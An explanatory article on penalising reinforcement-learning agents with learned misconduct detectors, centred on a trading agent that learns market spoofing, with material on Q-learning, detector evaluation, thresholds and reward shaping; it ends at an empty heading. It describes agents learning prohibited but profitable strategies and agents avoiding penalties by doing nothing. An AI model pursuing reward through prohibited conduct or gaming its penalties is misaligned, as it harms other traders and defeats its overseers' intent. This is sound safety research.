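# Using a Learned Misconduct Detector to Keep Reinforcement-Learning Agents from Prohibited Strategies

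## Reinforcement learning and strategies that pay but are prohibited

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent gets no instructions on how to do its task, only a number after each action as its reward. Over many attempts, it moves towards behaviour that increases the total. Engineers use reinforcement learning to control robots, play games and trade securities.

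Sometimes the agent's owner, or the law, prohibits the behaviour that earns the most reward. If the reward is profit and fraud is profitable, an agent can learn to commit fraud by trial and error. One remedy is to train a classifier on examples of the misconduct and use its output while the agent learns. This misconduct detector gives an action, or a sequence of actions, a score Θ between 0 (acceptable) and 1 (prohibited). Designers can lower the agent's reward when Θ is high, or leave the reward unchanged and use Θ to steer the choice of action. Both methods can reduce the misconduct, but they differ in what the agent ends up valuing because of how agents learn values.

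### How an agent learns what pays

At every step the agent is in some state, a description of its situation, and it picks an action. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes a trading agent whose state is a short list of yes-or-no facts, including whether it holds shares and whether it has unfilled orders. Its actions include buying at the going price, bidding slightly below it, selling, and cancelling orders. The reward is the money gained or lost when the agent sells, minus a small charge for every request it sends to the exchange.

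A policy assigns an action to every state, or a probability to each possible action if the choice is random. In learning, the agent searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, so whatever the designer leaves out of the reward does not count. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a post-office robot that earns reward for each form it stamps but none for helping a customer.

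Rewards often come late, so the total weights each reward by when it arrives. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, is the weight on a reward one step away. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, builds these estimates from experience alone. The agent needs no model of the market, only a consistent label for each state and each action. After each step it has four pieces of information: the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r it received and the new state s′. It then corrects one estimate:

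Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the largest Q-value among the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves.

Suppose the agent has no shares and buys some. The exchange charges 1, so r = −1. The agent's current Q-value for buying is 4, and its best Q-value in the next state, where it holds shares, is 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is 4 above the current Q-value. With α = 0.5, the update closes half of that gap, so the new Q-value for buying is 6.

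Now suppose that the trader, once it holds shares, can either sell them honestly for a reward of 10 or use a prohibited strategy for a reward of 25. Either choice ends the episode, so there is no later reward to add. The trader's legitimate performance, meaning the task reward it can obtain without the prohibited strategy, is 10.

If both Q-values start at 0 and α is 0.5, repeated honest sales raise the first to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, and on towards 10. A single trial of the prohibited strategy raises the second to 12.5, which is already more than the honest sale can ever reach, so plain Q-learning settles on the prohibited strategy. Earlier actions also gain value, because the update uses the best Q-value available next. The target for buying shares rises from 8 to −1 + 0.9 × 25 = 21.5. The purchase is legal, but most of its new value comes from the misconduct it makes possible.

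An agent must also try things, or it would never find out what they pay. Under epsilon-greedy selection it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the trader ends up choosing the prohibited strategy 95% of the time and the honest sale 5%. Boltzmann selection makes the odds depend on the Q-values themselves. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

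P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σⱼ exp(Q(s, j))

where the sum runs over all available actions j. At Q-values of 10 and 25, the honest sale comes up about once in 3.3 million choices. Units matter a great deal here. Count the same money in tens, so that the Q-values are 1 and 2.5, and the honest sale comes up 18% of the time. Many versions of the formula divide the Q-values by an adjustable "temperature" for this reason; Byrd rescales the rewards instead.

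An agent can discover a prohibited strategy through exploration, without anyone showing it the strategy. Once it has, both selection rules favour that strategy for the same reason they would favour a clever honest one.

### Why a hand-written rule is not enough

A designer can prevent many dangers by forbidding the strategy in code, for example by penalising a trading agent for volatile returns or barring a walking robot from limb movements that would tip it over. Byrd, who gives both examples, points out that they depend on harms the designer can measure immediately. The harm from spoofing is harder to measure this way. A spoofer places buy or sell orders intending to cancel them before anyone fills them, which misleads other traders about demand.

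On an electronic exchange, traders post bids to buy and offers to sell, and others can see how much is waiting at each price. A spoofer who owns shares posts several bids just below the best one. Other traders take this for demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer sells to them at the higher price and cancels the original bids. CME Group, which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and three other US futures exchanges, describes the same pattern in its notice *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026), in which a trader places large orders on one side of the market and a smaller genuine order on the other, then cancels the large orders as soon as the smaller one fills.

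Each step in this is permitted and routine. Byrd arranges the same eight steps in two orders, one spoofing and one innocent, which a rule that inspects actions one at a time cannot tell apart. In the spoofing version, the trader buys, places three low bids, sells, and cancels the three bids. In the innocent version, it places a bid and cancels it, sells, places two bids, buys, and cancels those two. The innocent trader has no bids standing when it sells, and because its two later bids are standing when it buys, any false impression of demand would only raise its own costs.

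Another problem with a rule about sequences is that nobody has written down the boundary. A ban on cancelling orders within a second of placing them would catch honest traders who react quickly to news and miss any spoofer willing to wait two seconds. Under CME Group's rule, no length of time makes an order safe, and an order can break the rule even if another trader fills part of it. The notice gives an incomplete list of eighteen factors that investigators may consider, from the size of the order to the trader's activity in related markets. Al Nahian and colleagues, drawing on the alignment researcher Nate Soares, make the general point that an open world contains endlessly many bad outcomes and that a capable agent can defeat the purpose of a set of rules without breaking any of them.

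A designer could remove the agent's ability to cancel orders. Byrd also tested a trader with this restriction, and it could not spoof, but the restriction prevents all honest cancellations as well.

Examples of spoofing are available because regulators have brought cases and researchers can program a spoofer and record what it does. In this situation, a classifier is more useful than a rule.

The task's reward also does not discourage spoofing, because the reward is profit and spoofing raises profit. A fine would lower it, but fines come far too late for the agent to learn from them. The US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), settled a spoofing case in May 2026. According to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026), the order alleged about 50 instances between January and September 2019, nearly seven years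 earlier. The trader allegedly placed the deceptive orders mainly in one Treasury bond contract while holding genuine positions in related contracts and in the bonds themselves, so a check confined to that contract could have missed the motive. He paid the fine without admitting or denying the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026).

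### Intent, and agents that may have none

The US Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and other derivatives, has explicitly prohibited spoofing since the Dodd-Frank Act amended it in 2010. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". Byrd applies this definition to a simulated stock market, although separate securities laws govern real stocks.

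The main official interpretation of the spoofing provision is the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), a policy statement to which CME Group's notice of July 2026 still refers. It requires intent "beyond recklessness", so the provision does not cover accidental, negligent or reckless trading, or orders cancelled as part of a good-faith attempt to trade. Industry commenters wanted the CFTC to also require an intent to manipulate the market, arguing that many legitimate practices could not otherwise be objectively distinguished from prohibited ones. The CFTC declined, so an intent to cancel is enough, and a single instance can be an offence.

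Under that definition, a person could hardly spoof by accident, but a learning agent could do something very similar. Byrd imagines a responsible developer who trains an agent only to make a profit and ends up with one that spoofs, and cautiously suggests that this might not currently be a violation. That is plausible under the spoofing provision alone, because the developer did not intend to cancel anything and a table of Q-values does not represent purpose. Still, the table can make cancellation nearly certain when the agent places a bid, and a court might find that close enough to an intent to cancel. The Act also restricts what a "person" may do, so the question of a violation concerns the people and firms behind the agent.

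CME Group's own rule is stricter on those people than the statute. It covers anyone who enters an order or causes it to be entered, and it prohibits reckless disregard for orderly trading, which the CFTC does not treat as spoofing. Investigators may infer intent from conduct that makes it more likely than not. An unintentional order does not break the rule by itself, but a firm that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent and detect errors may break this rule or others, including the one on supervision. A developer who sees the pattern in an agent's order records and leaves the agent running would have trouble claiming that the next instance was unintentional.

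The CFTC has not settled how all this applies to autonomous agents. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said in May 2026 that rules on the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated entities might come (Corso, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*, 2026). In October the agency scheduled a public forum on whether and how its framework covers trades that agents make for market participants. The agenda contained no proposed rule, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Spoofing by humans remains one of the CFTC's five enforcement priorities, according to an April briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance (2026).

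### What "normative" means, and where the idea came from

Researchers in this field call the behaviour they want "normative". Al Nahian and colleagues define normative behaviour as conforming to the norms a particular society expects its members to follow. They treat it as a well-defined part of value alignment, the broader aim of building systems that act only in ways that benefit people. Behaviour can be normative in this sense even if the society's norms are wrong. Their classifier learned from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip in which one boy misbehaves and the other behaves well, so its standard is the conduct of a model child in Western society when the strips appeared. Another society, or the same one fifty years later, might label some of the examples differently.

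An agent can thus be normative and still act wrongly, because a group's norms can be unjust and will not cover every harmful act. In the trading case, the relevant norms are those of a regulated market. An agent that avoids spoofing follows one of them but may still hurt other traders in ways that no rule addresses.

Reward shaping and policy shaping both predate their use against misconduct. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell formalized reward shaping, which adds extra feedback to an agent's reward. They wanted agents to learn faster, and they proved which additions leave the best policy unchanged. In 2013 Shane Griffith and colleagues introduced policy shaping, which applies human feedback to the choice of action without changing the reward. Al Nahian and colleagues replaced the human adviser with a classifier of normative behaviour in 2021, and tested it on agents in text-based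 games. A year later, Byrd applied their approach to misconduct that consists of a sequence of trades, using a detector that gives the last twenty order actions a single score.

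## How a misconduct detector is trained and what its errors mean

A misconduct detector learns from labelled examples, so someone must collect sequences of actions and mark the ones that contain the misconduct. Public market data is unsuitable because it is aggregated and anonymous, as Byrd points out, so nobody can tell which orders came from the same trader. Private records from a broker or a regulator can solve that problem, but the labeller must still judge what each trader intended. Byrd avoided both difficulties by simulating the whole market and programming the spoofer.

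### Training on simulated spoofers

Byrd filled an open-source market simulator with traders that followed legal strategies. 500 bid at random around a private valuation, and another 500 traded whenever the market price moved away from their own valuation. Ten fast traders predicted short-term price moves from the waiting buy and sell orders, which made them especially vulnerable to false orders.

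The spoofer followed hand-written instructions for buying shares, raising their price with false bids, and then selling. It kept moving the bids so that they stayed near the best price without anyone filling them. Byrd varied the size of the false bids and their distance from the best price, and ran the same trader in an "honest" mode without the manipulative steps.

The simulator recorded every order and cancellation. Byrd arranged each trader's actions for each day in sequence and cut the sequence into non-overlapping windows of twenty actions. The windows included four features of each action: its type (order or cancellation), its direction (buy or sell), its price relative to the best available, and the number of shares. Byrd labeled every window from an active spoofer "spoofing" and gave all other windows, including those from the honest mode, the opposite label.

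This produced 2,611,707 windows, of which 84,666 (about 3.2%) were spoofing. Byrd shuffled them and used 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for the final test. Byrd also repeated the rare spoofing examples during training so that the network could not do well by ignoring them.

Byrd compared six types of neural network. Four were recurrent networks, which process the actions one at a time and retain information from earlier ones. One was a convolutional network, which slides small pattern-matching filters along the window, and one was a plain feed-forward network, which processes all twenty actions at once. Each had a single output, the score Θ.

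Accuracy would be a poor way to compare them. A detector that never flagged anything would be right about 96.8% of the time, because that is the share of innocent windows. Byrd used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of all four possible outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of spoofing and innocent windows that the detector classifies correctly. FP and FN are the numbers of false positives (false alarms) and false negatives (misses). The coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector, about 0 for one that does no better than chance, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

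| Features used | Network | False alarms | Misses | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Recurrent | 294,816 | 7,055 | 0.000 |
| Quantity | Recurrent | 0 | 15,537 | 0.283 |
| Direction | Recurrent | 3,411 | 18 | 0.909 |
| Type | Recurrent | 556 | 18 | 0.983 |
| Type and direction | Recurrent | 88 | 4 | 0.997 |
| Type and direction | Convolutional | 36 | 1 | 0.999 |

The detector in the quantity row missed 92% of the spoofing and was still right about 97% of the time, which shows the weakness of accuracy as a measure. Adding price or quantity to type and direction did not help, so Byrd left both out and chose the convolutional network as the final detector.

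### What a score of 0.999 measures

The final detector recognised windows from Byrd's spoofing program almost perfectly. This is narrower than recognising spoofing, because the labels recorded only which trader produced each window, and nobody checked what happened in it.

The test was also easy, because shuffling the windows put neighbouring pieces of the same simulations into both the training and test sets. With only type and direction left, a program that repeats its routine will probably produce many identical windows, so the training set may have contained exact copies of some test windows. A harder test would keep whole simulations, or a spoofer with a different strategy, out of the training set.

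Type alone reached 0.983, so a list of orders and cancellations without prices, sizes or directions was nearly enough to identify the spoofer. In this simulator, the spoofer cancelled in a different pattern from everyone else. Real markets contain honest traders who cancel constantly, especially market makers, who post orders on both sides and revise them as prices move, but Byrd's population had no dedicated market maker. All six network types scored between 0.996 and 0.999, and such a high score from even the simplest design shows that the classes are easy to separate.

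Byrd tested the detector on two other hand-written traders, built from the same states and actions as the later learning agents. The average score was 0.842 for the spoofing trader and 0.000 for the honest one. So the detector works on a different program, although that program spoofs in much the same way as the original.

The detector can still be useful in Byrd's experiment, where the learning agent trades in the same simulator. But the figure of 0.999 is little evidence of how well the detector would work on a real exchange.

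### Detectors that read a single action

Most other detectors in this field read a short description of one action. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, trained theirs on 1,387 sentences from *Goofus & Gallant* strips published between 1995 and 2017, after replacing the boys' names with pronouns. As in Byrd's data, the label depended on who acted, so all of Gallant's actions were labelled normative and all of Goofus's non-normative.

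After training on half the sentences, BERT, a language model from 2018, classified 90.8% of the other half correctly. Twenty people who attempted the same task agreed with the comic only 82% of the time. The model probably did better because it had been trained on hundreds of the comic's verdicts.

The classifier did much worse on other texts. Frazier and colleagues tested it on *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook of story plots, and on plot summaries from science fiction. With no further training, it scored 74% on *Plotto* and 65% on science fiction. XLNet, a similar language model, scored 54% and 73%. The two models reached 84% on *Plotto* and 84% to 87% on science fiction only after extra training on labelled examples from each collection. Al Nahian and colleagues, who used the classifier in text games in 2021, report 83% and 85% as the results without extra training, but the tables in Frazier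 and colleagues' paper do not support this.

The published precision and recall imply that about three-quarters of the *Plotto* items belonged to one class, so a program that always chose that class would have matched the classifier's 74% accuracy. The classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.34 shows that a little of what it learned did carry over to *Plotto*.

These tests also left out the difficult cases. Five people labelled each *Plotto* item, and the researchers discarded any item with more than one dissenter. They discarded science fiction items with even one dissenter. These rules removed 38% of one collection and 44% of the other, but an agent will meet disputable situations as well as clear ones.

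Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025), in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*, raised BERT's accuracy on the comic to 94%. A program that judges whether a text's tone is positive or negative scored only 62% on the same sentences, so the classifier must be detecting more than unpleasant wording. The 94% depends on the choice of data. BERT scored 73% when they trained and tested it only on the 819 panels for which they had usable pictures, and a model that also used the pictures reached 77%. Their models had trouble with a sentence in which a boy tells his father that he thinks he broke his camera and is sorry. Breaking the camera is bad and admitting it is good, but the sentence can have only one label.

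A larger source of labels is ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgements that Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). RoBERTa-large, a larger variant of BERT, scored 90.4% on the dataset's ordinary test of commonsense morality and 63.4% on a hard version, which contains the examples that two smaller trained models got most wrong. Mahadi, Safwan and colleagues (2025), in *Ethic-BERT*, fine-tuned BERT more thoroughly and got 86.5% on the ordinary test and 50% on the hard one, which is no better than guessing.

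The hard test is somewhat unfair to these models because its filter was built from compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so it collected examples that this family of models tends to get wrong. A current large language model would probably do far better. But designers still choose small models because a detector may have to score every available action at every step.

The ETHICS model did only moderately well at identifying immoral actions in games. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) gave it the word "I" followed by the action, with no description of the situation. They generated 100 possible actions at each step of expert playthroughs of 25 text adventures and compared the model's scores with their own annotations. The model scored a randomly chosen immoral action above a randomly chosen acceptable one 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

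### What a sequence adds

A detector that scores single actions can recognise an act that is obviously wrong, such as hitting someone. It is less reliable when the wrong depends on circumstances. Taking a lamp is theft if it belongs to somebody else, but the sentence "I take the lamp" contains no information about who owns it. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier ignores everything outside the sentence. Hendrycks and colleagues add that some acts are recognisably immoral only from their consequences, which are not available to a detector that gives its score before the agent acts.

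Al Nahian and colleagues found that the phrasing of an action could also strongly affect whether it counted as normative. To keep their own phrasing from deciding the result, they asked 50 people to describe the actions in their games and used three descriptions of each.

A detector that scored each of the eight steps in Byrd's spoofing and innocent examples separately and added up the scores would give both examples the same total. A sequence detector can tell them apart because it also receives the order of the steps. Byrd chose network types that could use this order, but it is less clear whether the trained network relied on it, because Byrd reports no comparison with a simple count of the cancellations in each window.

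A sequence detector can still use only what is in its window. Byrd's window omits times, so a bid that stood for an hour looks the same as one that stood for a millisecond. It also omits prices and sizes, although CME Group's investigators may consider an order's size. A trader who spreads one manipulation over more than twenty actions, or over two accounts, might escape detection. The detector also needs a full window before it can give a score, so Byrd assumed that each agent's first twenty actions were acceptable.

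A high score applies to the whole window of twenty actions and does not identify which action caused it. The agent has to learn that from experience.

### Rare misconduct and false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 windows, 10 of which contain misconduct. Its recall, the share of misconduct it catches, is 90%, and it wrongly flags 1% of the windows without misconduct. It will then flag 9 of the 10 windows with misconduct and about 100 of the 9,990 without it. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 9 out of 109, or about 8%.

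In general, if a fraction p of all windows contains misconduct,

precision = (recall × p) / [recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)]

When misconduct is rare, innocent windows so outnumber guilty ones that even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Byrd's detector would largely avoid this problem if its test results held elsewhere. In testing, it wrongly flagged about one innocent window in 14,000. At that rate, about 93% of its flags would be correct even if only one window in a thousand contained spoofing.

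Classifiers tested on less familiar material have performed much worse. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a separate classifier for each of 15 attributes, such as killing, stealing and deception, in a collection of text games called MACHIAVELLI. Each classifier was a version of ModernBERT, an updated and faster BERT, and took the scene and the proposed choice as input. The researchers trained on one set of games and tested on another, a stricter test than Byrd's shuffled windows.

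The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy and 89.6% recall, but some attributes had only about 100 positive examples against nearly 20,000 negative ones. The trespassing classifier had 93.5% accuracy and 96.6% recall, yet its published scores imply a precision of about 7%, or roughly 13 false alarms for every correct flag. The unfair treatment classifier was the worst, with about 75 false alarms for every correct flag. Physical harm is much more common in these games, and about 45% of that classifier's flags were correct.

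The base rate also changes as the agent learns. If the agent in the example above spoofed in half of its 10,000 windows, the same detector would flag 4,500 windows with spoofing and only 50 without it, so nearly every penalty would be deserved. As the agent gives up spoofing, fewer flags are correct, but the false alarms continue. A detector that works well will therefore eventually penalise mostly innocent behaviour, and its false-positive rate matters most at the end of training.

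### Choosing a threshold

Many designs flag everything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but also raises more false alarms.

The right threshold for flagging misconduct depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A miss lets the agent keep the profit from misconduct, which teaches it to repeat the misconduct and may expose its owner to prosecution. A false alarm teaches it to avoid something harmless, such as cancelling an order after the news has changed. If M is the harm from a miss and F the harm from a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile when the probability of misconduct is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, this threshold is about 2%.

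Designers cannot compare Θ directly with that number. Both Byrd and Mujtaba's team trained their networks on a much higher share of misconduct than the original data contained, which pushes the scores up. Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of windows with and without misconduct gives a window a score of 0.9. If the score is well calibrated, the evidence favours misconduct by 9 to 1. But if only one window in a thousand contains misconduct, the odds before seeing the evidence were 1 to 999. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. At the costs above, the designer should let that window pass.

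Mujtaba and colleagues prioritize recall because a missed violation may lead to harm, whereas a false alarm in their games mostly makes the agent more cautious. That is reasonable for a game, but a trading firm loses money when its agent learns to avoid honest trades.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead fixed the false-positive rate. They set the threshold at 0.39, where their detector flagged 10% of acceptable game actions. If an agent had 50 acceptable actions to choose from, the detector would flag about five. They still preferred the threshold to the raw score, because the raw score slightly lowered the value of every action, including harmless ones, and so interfered more with the agent's learning.

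### Whose norms the labels express

A detector can only reproduce the judgements in its labels. The comic is American, and Frazier and colleagues also used US-based workers to label *Plotto*, after removing openly racist or misogynistic plots. They note that anyone who swapped the labels could train a classifier that favours bad behaviour, since the method does not depend on the norms being good.

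The ETHICS labels came from people in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the researchers dropped examples on which the labelers disagreed. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* reports that annotators in India later matched 93.9% of the labels. This is good evidence that people in different countries agree on the clear cases, but it is not evidence that they agree on the disputed cases, which had already been removed from the dataset.

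People who agree that an act is wrong may still disagree about why. In 2025 Al Nahian and colleagues asked three people per comic panel which of 27 principles, such as being responsible, the action upheld or violated. Agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, choose the principles and asked people to check a sample. Its labels were more consistent, but they start from the model's judgement, and the reviewers could only accept or reject them.

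The norm against spoofing comes from a statute, so there is less room to argue about whose norm it is, but the training examples reflect Byrd's idea of how a spoofer behaves. The CFTC's guidance, as Byrd summarises it, covers attempts to push prices up or down, as well as orders meant to overload a quotation system or delay other people's trades. Byrd's program only placed false bids to raise the price of shares it owned. A trader who placed false offers to push the price down and then bought cheaply would be breaking the same law, but the detector had no training examples of this and might well give it a low score.

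## Using the detector as a penalty in the reward

The simplest way to use a detector's score is to lower the agent's reward whenever the score is high. The agent then learns Q-values for a task in which misconduct earns less reward. Researchers call this reward shaping, a term from earlier work with the opposite aim.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The original kind of reward shaping adds small rewards for progress so that an agent finds a distant goal sooner, but this can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding back. The agent kept collecting the reward by riding in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

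Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that any policy that is best with the extra term is also best without it, and the reverse. To see why, add up the extra terms over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, discounting each by when it arrives:

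[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. With γ = 1, the cyclist would lose on the way back exactly what it gained on the way out.

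The shaping lowers each optimal Q-value by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in state s, so it doesn't affect epsilon-greedy or Boltzmann action selection. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, given the same experiences, a Q-learner with this kind of shaping makes exactly the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s).

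A misconduct penalty must not be potential-based, because a potential-based term leaves the advantage of misconduct unchanged. The trader that holds shares can end the episode with an honest sale for 10 or a prohibited one for 25. The term adds −Φ(holding shares) to both, so the gap stays at 15 whatever the potential is. Giving a bad state a low potential does not help either. Suppose the state with false bids standing has a potential of −20 and all others have 0. With γ = 0.9, entering that state subtracts 18 from the reward. Leaving it adds 20, which is worth 18 when discounted back one step, so the two cancel.

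Ng and colleagues also proved that an extra term of any other form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. This is a hazard for someone who only wants faster learning, but normative reward shaping depends on it, because the penalty is supposed to make a different policy best. The theorem does not guarantee that the new best policy is the one the designer wanted. That depends on the formula and the size of the penalty.

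### The formulas in use

Byrd multiplies the reward by one minus the detector's score:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

He does this only when the agent sells its shares for more than it paid. Hendrycks and colleagues instead subtract a fixed 0.5 from the reward of any action that their moral classifier flags. In general, subtraction gives r′ = r − λΘ, where λ is the penalty weight, or r′ = r − λ for flagged actions only.

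Al Nahian and colleagues also multiply the reward r by the classifier's output, but their classifier has two outputs, L_norm for "normative" and L_non for "non-normative". Both are raw scores that can be any positive or negative number, not probabilities. One of their agents, GG-pos (after *Goofus & Gallant*), learns from r × L_norm, and another, GG-mix, learns from r × (L_norm − L_non).

The formulas differ most when the task reward is zero or negative. In this table the detector considers the action bad in every case:

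| Formula | Reward of 10 becomes | Reward of 0 becomes | Reward of −10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(1 − Θ), with Θ = 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The same, on profitable sales only (Byrd) | 1 | 0 | −10 |
| r − λΘ, with Θ = 0.9 and λ = 20 | −8 | −18 | −28 |
| GG-mix, with L_norm − L_non = −2 | −20 | 0 | 20 |

Multiplying by 1 − Θ shrinks losses as well as profits, so a trader about to sell at a loss would do better if it looked like a spoofer. Byrd avoids this by applying the penalty only to profitable sales. GG-mix has a worse problem. It rewards an action that is both harmful and bad for the task, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. GG-pos uses only L_norm, so if L_norm is 3 and L_non is 4, the agent's reward triples even though the classifier rates the action as more likely to be "non-normative".

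Both formulas multiply the task reward, so they have no effect when that reward is zero. In the post-office game of Al Nahian and colleagues, helping a customer earns no task reward. Neither formula can make helping attractive, and the agents trained with them hardly ever helped. The formulas also don't penalize misconduct that earns no task reward.

Subtracting a penalty works whatever the size of the reward, but the designer has to know how much reward misconduct earns. In a text game, a deduction of 0.5 is enough to discourage cruelty that earns no reward, but not cruelty that earns a whole point. Hendrycks and colleagues found that 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert playthroughs of their games were immoral.

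Any penalty in the reward also arrives after the action, so the detector can take the consequences into account.

### How large the penalty must be

Under Byrd's formula, a score of 0.9 reduces the trader's prohibited 25 to 2.5, well below the honest 10. A score of 0.5 reduces it only to 12.5, and the prohibited strategy still wins. The two are equal when 25 × (1 − Θ) = 10, which gives Θ = 0.6. In general, if H is the legitimate performance and M is what the misconduct pays, the score must exceed

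1 − H / M

The more profitable the misconduct, the higher the detector's score has to be. If misconduct paid 1,000 instead of 25, the score would have to exceed 0.99. Profit ratios this large can occur. In Byrd's market, a trader that could not cancel orders averaged $405 a day, and one that learned to spoof averaged $61,764. If those had been the only two choices, a score of 0.99 would have been slightly too low.

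Byrd's formula also never makes a profit negative, so if the trader had no honest sale available, it would still prefer a penalised reward of 2.5 to nothing.

A subtractive penalty has no such floor. Suppose the detector gives the prohibited sale a score of 0.9 and the honest sale a score of 0.1. The honest sale is better when

10 − 0.1λ > 25 − 0.9λ

which requires λ > 15 / 0.8 = 18.75. With λ = 20, the prohibited sale is worth 7 and the honest one 8. The honest trader has thus lost a fifth of its reward to a penalty it did not deserve.

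A larger λ makes the misconduct less attractive but also increases the penalty from false alarms. Buying the shares costs 1, so with γ = 0.9 the purchase is worth −1 + 0.9 × (10 − 0.1λ). If λ exceeds about 89, this value is negative, and a trader that can earn 0 by staying out of the market will do so. The designer therefore has to choose λ between 18.75 and about 89.

With a poor detector, no suitable weight exists. If the scores were 0.6 and 0.4, λ would have to exceed 75 to make honesty the better choice, but by then the honest sale would be worth −20. Ignoring the cost of the purchase, a usable weight exists only if

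Θ(prohibited) / Θ(honest) > M / H

Here M / H is 2.5. The ratio of scores is 9 for the first detector and 1.5 for the second. The same calculation works for a binary detector, with the probability of a flag in place of the score.

Passing the break-even point is also not enough under Boltzmann selection. With Byrd's formula and Θ = 0.61, the prohibited sale is worth 9.75, and the trader would still choose it 44% of the time. The honest sale must be worth about 4.6 more than the prohibited one to bring that below 1%. In the subtractive example, this raises the minimum λ from 18.75 to about 24.5.

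### When the penalty stops the agent from acting

An experiment in *NormGym* (2026), a set of test environments for norm-following, suggests that a penalty can easily stop agents from completing their task as well as from misbehaving. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network instead of a table. They earned 10 points for each advance towards a goal and lost 0.1 per step, 20 for each violation of a norm they had to infer, and 5 for each collision. Without the norm and collision penalties, two versions of the agent completed the task in 100% and 98.3% of trials on a familiar layout. With those penalties, the completion rates fell to 10.7% and 16.0%.

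The share of trials in which the agent both completed the task and respected the norm rose only slightly, from 6.7% to 8.0% for one version and from 8.7% to 12.7% for the other. The agents seem to have avoided violations partly by waiting. The experiment changed the norm and collision penalties together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, got much better results from penalties on language-model agents that carry out tasks such as system administration. An agent trained on a penalty alone scores best by doing nothing, which they call the "inaction trap". In their tests, the task success of such agents fell to zero in every run. To prevent this, they keep the reward for finishing the task as the main incentive and penalise only specific bad actions, never a lack of progress. They also give a small credit for the compliant alternative and start training with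 a few demonstrations of it, so that the agent learns it has another option.

On a benchmark of real shell commands, the penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The agent completed about 10% of the tasks, compared with 12% without the penalty, a difference within the noise. It issued about three times as many productive commands, so it had not become passive. The success rate was too low to show much about how the penalty would affect a competent agent's performance, though success stayed high in the researchers' simpler simulated tasks.

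Li and Shi's penalties come from fixed rules that a program can check with certainty, such as a ban on deleting a database. A learned detector is less reliable, and their results do not show how well the method would work with false alarms. Their advice about the compliant alternative still applies to the trader, because a penalty on spoofing is more likely to produce honest trading if the agent has already learned that honest trading is profitable.

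### How the penalty reaches earlier actions

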